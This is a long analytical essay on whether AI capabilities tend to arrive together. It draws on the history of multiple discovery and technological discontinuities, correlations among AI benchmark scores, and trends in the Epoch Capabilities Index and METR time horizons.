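Clusters can also consist of the same discovery made several times. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone almost simultaneously. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it. (Roughly)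 Daily (2025) reports that Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, had 261 examples and observed that people had been independently discovering the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

Simonton replied that chance could produce such lists even if no discovery was inevitable. Suppose many people are working towards a discovery that has become possible, each with a small chance of success, and that on average one of them succeeds. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. About 37% of such discoveries would have no discoverer, 37% one, and 26% two or more. In 1978, Simonton found that this kind of model predicted almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A 1979 study of 579 multiple discoveries gave the most support to chance as an explanation, and the next most to the spirit of the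 times.

The model implies that many discoveries fail to happen when they could, which goes against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. But it also assumes that many people could have made the same discovery at the same time, and they could because they shared knowledge and tools. Chance determines only how many of them succeed.

Lists of famous coincidences can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that one person made alone. Clancy collected better estimates in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biologists, who file each protein structure in a shared database before publishing, found that 2.9% of proteins had been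 solved independently by more than one team. The rate seems far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, while inventors filed millions of successful applications.

Important work attracts more rivals. Proteins that several teams solved earned 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as a typical group. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas whose value people can see beforehand, and rare for others.

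AI companies can see the value of a model that writes software or finds security flaws, so we would expect several to build one. Clancy supposes that there might be a 10% chance each year that a rival also finds an important result, which would give the first discoverer even odds of being alone for six and a half years. Gaps in AI have been much shorter. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. Clancy's figure is for people who don't know that someone else has succeeded, whereas leading AI companies watch one another closely and use similar chips and methods. The evidence here shows that rivals soon follow when a capability is obviously valuable, but not that different capabilities arrive together.

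### Jumps worth a century of progress

A single capability can also surprise people by jumping far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) searched the history of technology for such jumps and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. It has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable extension of it would have reached the new record.

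*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps in the trends it examined. It gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
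| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
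| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. Hanson was therefore right that most progress comes in smaller steps, but 14% is a lot for ten events. In trends with at least one such jump, the share was 38%. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps and asked the public to suggest some. For that reason, it treats its results as a loose upper bound.

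The size of some jumps also depends on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. AI forecasters have to make the same choice of curve when they judge whether a new model is ahead of its trend.

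Some of the ten jumps came close together. Three came within about a decade in the mid-nineteenth century, and two of those are connected, because the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. Grace doubted that either the ship or the telegraph had caused the other's jump, since an earlier cable had worked without the ship, and wondered whether it was an unusually good time for ambitious individuals with expensive plans. The Paris Gun and the Atlantic flight came a year apart, and the First World War contributed to both, since the plane was a modified bomber. A shared cause is plausible in each case, but ten events over more than four thousand years are too few to test it.

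### How steady progress produced a sudden record

Transatlantic flight shows that a jump can occur without a jump in the underlying technology. By the early twentieth century, ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, so it couldn't set a transatlantic speed record.

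Planes improved in both speed and range between 1903 and 1919, but their speed did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles, the shortest practical route. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvements in speed entered the record at once. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

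Physics made a jump almost unavoidable for missiles. An intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast the rest of the way. Grace calculated that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds in the late 1950s. Unless rockets took centuries to reach that speed, the first one to cross would far exceed the previous record. Grace points out that people could have predicted this from the separate trend in rocket speeds.

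AI might have thresholds like this. Suppose a model does tasks of twenty steps, and an error at any step ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes about 12% of the tasks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady gains in reliability would take the model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. If coding, planning experiments and breaking into networks all took about twenty steps and the model were equally reliable at each, all three would become practical at about the same time. The model would already have had the skills, but low reliability would have limited their use, as short range did for aeroplanes.

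Warning time therefore depends heavily on what people measure. Someone who watched only the Atlantic record in 1918 would have seen ships improving slowly, but tracking the range of aircraft might have given them years of notice. The equivalent for AI would be to track success on single steps and partial solutions long before a model can complete the whole task. That works only if people know which component is the bottleneck, which was easier to see in 1903 than it usually is for AI.

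### Jumps often come with faster growth

Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic of 1987 and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. In 1956 a British plane, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the trend in airspeed by a modest 19 years, but the pace of improvement rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year.

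If the pattern holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, and people who see one should prepare for the next capability sooner than the old trend suggests. That would partly make up for the lack of warning before the jump. Grace called the finding a quick observation that needs checking.

When measurements are far apart, faster growth can look like a jump. Suppose a trend rises by 2 units a year, then speeds up to 20, and the next measurement comes ten years later. It will show 200 units of progress, which would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. AI Impacts' method would score this as a 90-year jump, even though progress was smooth apart from the change of speed. Some of the 14 cases may therefore each be a single event that the method recorded twice, once as a jump and once as faster growth. With AI, more frequent testing would guard against this.

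Jumps also seem to be more common in a product's features than in its performance. AI Impacts separated features, such as the size of a ship, from performance at the product's main job, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, including doubtful ones, while the six trends in performance averaged 0.3 and had no large jumps. Six trends is a small sample, but the result fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in things that many people are trying hard to improve.

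The history of technology also gives a reason to worry that abilities nobody set out to maximise may well be the ones that jump, since dangerous abilities are often of this kind. AI companies compete directly on coding, so it will probably improve fairly smoothly. Hacking, which Anthropic traced to Mythos Preview's coding and reasoning, is more like a ship's size, a by-product of pursuing the main goal.

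### From centuries to months

Only two of AI Impacts' trends came from AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One was programs' error rate in an annual image-labelling contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the contest had just two years of earlier results for comparison. The other was the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. That trend was so smooth that a program four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out.

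A ten-year threshold is far too coarse for AI today. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in cyber skills. That lead is far too small for AI Impacts' list, but a lead of that size was enough to make the repairs late in the earlier example of the industrial controllers. Innovation counts are also too coarse, because three capabilities that arrive in one week add as much to a yearly total as three that arrive over twelve months.

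One could judge a jump against the length of its trend instead. The cyber trend went back only to early 2025, so Mythos Preview's seven-month jump was nearly half its length, which is large by that standard. But Grace was least willing to call a jump robust when the trend was short, because a few unusual results can shift the whole line.

AI Impacts' rates give very different forecasts depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per new data point. A typical trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, someone who tracked ten AI capabilities would see one jump a century. But AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were such jumps. If each of the ten capabilities had six new records a year, that rate would give a jump nearly every year. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers went looking for jumps, and a jump counted per data point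 would be large only relative to AI's own pace. The two forecasts still differ by a factor of 84, and the history of ships, bridges and bombs doesn't show which is closer for AI.

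## How closely benchmark scores move together across models

Historians of technology have to judge from dates alone whether inventions were connected. AI researchers can also compare the scores of hundreds of models on the same tests. If the models that are best at mathematics are usually also the best at coding and biology, the three skills probably share a cause, though they might still arrive years apart.

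### Measuring the link between benchmarks

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and tests each one on coding, mathematics and biology. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Month of release | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Biology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 36 | 27 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 34 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| D | 18 | 72 | 58 | 45 |
| E | 24 | 76 | 65 | 40 |
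| F | 30 | 74 | 67 | 65 |

Rank correlation measures how far two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. With *n* models and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Coding and mathematics scores rank the models in the same order, except that E and F swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. It is also 0.94 for mathematics and biology, and 0.83 for coding and biology.

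Principal component analysis can summarize many benchmarks at once. Researchers rescale the benchmarks to have the same spread, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, called the first component. In the example, the first component is close to a plain average of the three scores and accounts for 93% of the variance, so one number could replace all three with little loss of information. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would account for about a third of the variance, or somewhat more with so few models.

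Factor analysis starts from the equation given earlier, in which each skill is a common factor times a loading, plus a specific part. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations and set aside the variance specific to a single benchmark. They usually state a factor's share as a percentage of the remaining, common variance, so it isn't directly comparable with a principal component's share. To decide how many factors to keep, many use parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors larger than chance would produce.

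### One factor accounts for most of the differences

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, each pair of which shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

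Human test scores show a similar pattern. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied the same methods to language models in 2023 and found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests taken by 591 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights in a model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

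Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. That share is somewhat uncertain because most models lacked scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the nearest matches in the data, which tends to make scores look more alike than they are.

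The second component was only borderline significant. It gave high weight to operating a computer and working through long tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced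 mathematics.

The difference matters for warning time. If the deep explanation is right, a dangerous skill could appear in a model that nobody had trained for it. If the contingent explanation is right, the skill would lag until a developer invested in it, and outsiders might notice the investment. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which Anthropic traced to coding and reasoning, fits the deep explanation, at least for closely related skills. The link between coding and laboratory biology is much less clear.

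### Later models are better at everything

The main objection to these figures is that they might only reflect the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on different tests would correlate across models from those years even if each skill had improved for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about benchmarks that span many years. For example, METR's time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, so sorting the models by date alone would put them in roughly the right order of capability.

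Researchers can test the objection by adjusting for date. They fit a trend to each benchmark and subtract it, which leaves how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicts. In the invented table, the coding trend rises by 10 points per release, from 30 to 80. Model D scored 72 when its date predicted 60, so it was 12 points ahead. After the same adjustment to every score, coding and mathematics still have a correlation of 0.97 (calculated from the scores rather than the ranks), but biology's correlation with each of them is zero. The first component's share falls from 93% to 66%. Biology had seemed closely related to the other two only because it improved over the same two and a half years.

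Zhu applied this test to a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The factor results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variance of the leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

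The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. It also depends on how models are counted, and was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each model once rather than once per reasoning setting. Before looking at the data, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and reported that the main result narrowly missed this prediction. Parallel analysis of the adjusted scores still supported only one factor.

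Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models that had scores on five well-known benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the time trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The lowest, 0.47, was between primary-school arithmetic and graduate-level science questions.

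Adjusting for release date can remove too much of the correlation between scores. If developers use more compute every year and this improves all skills, the adjustment removes the effect of compute along with any coincidental correlation. It can also remove too little, because developers sell large and small models at the same time. The large ones are better at nearly everything, so differences in size would keep scores correlated even among models released on the same day.

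Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of weights, then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. This adjustment lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

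These models are not fully independent of one another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on the same leaderboard are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. Copies share the strengths and weaknesses of the model they came from, so two skills can look related just because one popular original has both.

Nobody has controlled for date, size and common ancestry together in a large sample of leading models. Zhu came closest, by adjusting for date and training compute in the 58 cases where compute was known. The leading factor's share then fell by 9.3 percentage points.

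Still, the correlation remains in all three studies, and the central estimates preserve more than half of it. Models that are better than their contemporaries at one skill tend to be better at others too, so time alone doesn't explain the correlation. The best-funded companies may simply work harder on everything, as they would in Epoch AI's contingent world.

### Are skills separating?

Krakauer argues that the common factor is getting weaker. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer's explanation is that companies used to follow the same recipe of larger models and more data, and then began to specialise.

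The first period had eight models and the last had four. If four models got random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore close to what we would expect with no common factor, but four models are too few to rule out a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small for a statistical test.

The correlation between skills also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose each skill is the sum of a common factor and a specific part, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 1. If the common factor has a standard deviation of 3 across the models, any two skills have a correlation of 0.9, and the first of four components accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If the models are more alike and the common factor's standard deviation is only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first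 component's share falls to 62.5%. Krakauer found almost exactly this fall, but here it happens without any change in how the skills depend on one another.

The models in Krakauer's data became more alike. On a general scale from 0 to 100, Llama 2 scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58, though both were released in 2023. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100. By then, scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, and the remaining differences among models that answer nearly everything correctly are partly luck.

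A more robust comparison in the same paper uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The first component's share fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% between April and September 2024. Both periods are short, so the time trend can't explain much of the fall, but a narrower range of models could. If the decline is real, it began before the first reasoning models came out. When Krakauer pooled all the models on the four benchmarks, adding them in order of release, the share stayed above 90% throughout.

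Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign that progress in one skill comes at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25, even without any trade-off between skills. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one has to be below average on others.

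Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures how closely benchmark scores move together using effective dimensionality, which ranges from 1, when all benchmarks measure the same thing, to the number of benchmarks, when they are unrelated. Wang compared all the models on a leaderboard with the half that had the best average scores.

| Data | Benchmarks | All models | Best half |
|---|---|---|---|
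| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Both versions combined | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Epoch AI's collection | 31 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

In the first three rows, skills look more separate among the better models. Wang concludes that a general factor dominates across all the models and that other differences become visible among the best ones. That is a fair description, but it isn't evidence of change over time, because choosing the best half narrows the range of models, which raises the number even if the skills depend on one another just as before. In the fourth row, skills look less separate among the better models. This row covers the widest variety of tasks, including agents and writing. But its best half has only about two dozen models, so chance correlations among the 31 benchmarks would pull the number down.

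Some evidence that capabilities can improve separately comes from the effects of training choices. *BenchScope* (2026) cites an experiment in which training models to produce long chains of reasoning made them better at formal reasoning but worse at following instructions. Hardy and colleagues found that gains from scaling on one benchmark can accompany losses on another, although a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described their data best. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese models, reports pilot data suggesting that capabilities are becoming “increasingly orthogonal”, meaning that improving a model's performance on legal tasks need not improve its logic.

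Automatic rewards may account for some of this, since they favour skills that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A gap could therefore be opening between the two kinds of skill, but most of the benchmarks in these studies have answers that are easy to mark, so they would show little of it.

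The common factor held up in the larger samples from 2026. In Zhu's July data, which include many reasoning models, every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. Four of the twelve benchmarks were proxies for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. When Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, a simple average explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised that only to 81%, and the gain disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical models.

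Skills may be separating a little, but nobody has shown that they are. A proper test would compare models released within a few months of each other, repeat the comparison every year, use benchmarks where no model is close to the maximum score, and correct for how widely the models differ in overall ability. If skills are separating, many capabilities are less likely to arrive at once, and coding scores are a less reliable early sign of skills in other fields.

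### Correlated scores can arrive far apart

Suppose that a skill in the invented table starts to matter at a score of 50%. Coding and mathematics both cross that threshold with model D, and biology crosses it a year later with model F. Coding and biology each have a rank correlation of 0.94 with mathematics, so the correlation doesn't show whether two skills cross the threshold at the same time or a year apart.

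Correlations between benchmark scores can't show when capabilities will arrive, because ranking or rescaling the scores beforehand removes each benchmark's average. A test on which every model scores about 20% then looks the same as one on which every model scores about 80%. Subtracting 40 points from every score on one benchmark would leave its correlations with the others unchanged, but the skill it measures might reach its threshold years later.

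For the same reason, models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, though the *ADELE technical blog* calls these claims inconsistent. If all models are good at mathematics and bad at counting objects in pictures, and the better ones are better at both, a single factor will account for the differences between models while every model stays jagged. The blog's stronger objection is that a moderate set of benchmarks, many of them about reasoning and mathematics, can't reveal how many capabilities exist across all the tasks that matter.

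In an analysis that allowed model size to affect several capabilities separately, Kearns found three main groups of skills. All three improved with size, but they appeared at different sizes. The first group, which covered simple counting and reading formulas, improved in fairly small models. The second covered logical deduction and sarcasm. The third, keeping track of changes over many steps, was mostly present in the largest models.

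Studies of score levels are therefore good evidence that capabilities depend on a common factor, but weak evidence that they cluster. A better test of clustering is whether a release that brings an unusually large gain in one skill also brings unusually large gains in others. In the invented table, the gains in coding from one model to the next are −2, 4, 34, 4 and −2 points, and those in mathematics are −2, 3, 30, 7 and 2. Their correlation is 0.99. The gains in biology are −5, 25, 10, −5 and 25, which have zero correlation with the gains in either of the other skills. Coding and mathematics both improved most with model D, while biology's largest gains came with other models.

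No published study seems to have made this calculation for real models across many benchmarks, though some come close. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) followed the reasoning scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models over several years. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested successive versions of Google's Gemini on 428 questions in nine subtests. It found that each version brought a larger gain than the last, but visual reasoning developed unevenly.

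The nearest is Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, which covers 34 models from ten companies but only two benchmarks. One is SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, and the other is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between the two. That again is a correlation of levels, but Amin also lists the scores, so one can work out some gains. These are five steps between leading models:

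| Step | Gain in coding (points) | Gain in science (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.8 | +2.9 |

The evidence here that gains come together depends on the first row. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.7 with that row and about −0.5 without it. The first row also covers the longest gap between releases, about eight months, and a longer gap gives every skill more time to improve. Researchers would need to correct for gap length to avoid mistaking slow release schedules for clustering.

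It would also need scores from the same tester under the same conditions. Amin took most of the scores from the companies' own reports. Measurement error affects gains more than levels. If each score is uncertain by 2 points, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 2.8 points, which is as large as several of the gains in the table. Such errors would hide a real connection between skills.

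Benchmark gains are also hard to compare with each other. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark may be much easier or much harder than a rise from 90% to 95%, depending on which questions remain. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by checking only whether each gain was larger or smaller than usual for that benchmark at that level. Or they could drop the scale and record the dates on which models cross thresholds chosen in advance.

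Finally, it would need many more releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between gains, researchers would need about 85 steps from one model to the next. Amin's 34 models from ten companies provide at most 24 steps, so they could reliably reveal only a correlation above about 0.55. Companies could supply many more steps by testing the versions they train between releases.

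## When AI progress changed speed, and in which skills

Correlations between benchmark scores don't show when skills improved. To find out whether several skills began to improve faster within the same few months, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years, which a single benchmark rarely does. Two measures cover a long enough period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates models by their time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Progress on both measures sped up in 2024, the year the first reasoning models came out.

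### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores climb as models improve. It is steep when the questions are similarly hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

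The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, which puts its capability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on a hard benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty. Model C takes both and scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 3 units above that difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below. The hard benchmark must therefore be 4 units harder than the easy one, and B must be 4 units more capable than A.

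Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI says the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI chose both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

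The ECI is calculated without dates or training compute, so a trend in it can't come from an assumption about how fast models improve. But the method does assume that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. For example, Claude models did better at repairing software than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

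### Measuring tasks in human time

The ECI infers how hard a benchmark is from the scores that models get on it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the difficulty of a task is the time it takes a person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs a model on each task several times and fits another logistic curve:

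chance of success = σ(slope × (log of horizon − log of human time))

The 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when this curve gives the model an even chance of completing it. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

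*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of data that METR released in January 2026, reports that growth in time horizons had sped up from about threefold a year to about tenfold. The analysis predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, made up a sizeable share of compute spending. No slowdown had shown up by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year.

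Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In March, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks from only about 80 families of similar tasks. The suite is weakest on long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged it in January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

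ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that scales every task's time equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether it did.

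### Three measures out of four

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Two allowed a break, either between reasoning models and other models or at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a curve that accelerates very slowly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

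A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error over the following six months. It then added one data point at a time, repeating the test until the data ran out. It also dropped observations to see whether the same curve still predicted best.

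The ECI, the time horizon and mathematics all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across all three, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly bending curves fit individual measures about as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change was sudden, and only a sudden jump would count as clustering.

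The three measures also cover fewer skills than they seem to. METR's tasks are mainly programming, and the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks that are also in the mathematics index. These data therefore establish a speed-up only in mathematics and programming.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in speed.

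### How far reasoning models jumped ahead

Epoch AI updated the ECI trends with data from 1 September 2026. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the record among reasoning models has risen by 14. The table compares some record-holders with the older, slower trend, which is extrapolated for the last two models.

| Model | Release | ECI | Non-reasoning trend on that date |
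|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 |

When o1-mini came out, the reasoning trend was 4.7 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. If important thresholds were 3 points apart, as in the earlier example, a jump of that size would cross one or two of them at once. The reasoning trend has also risen faster since then, and by June 2026 the frontier was nearly three years ahead of the old trend.

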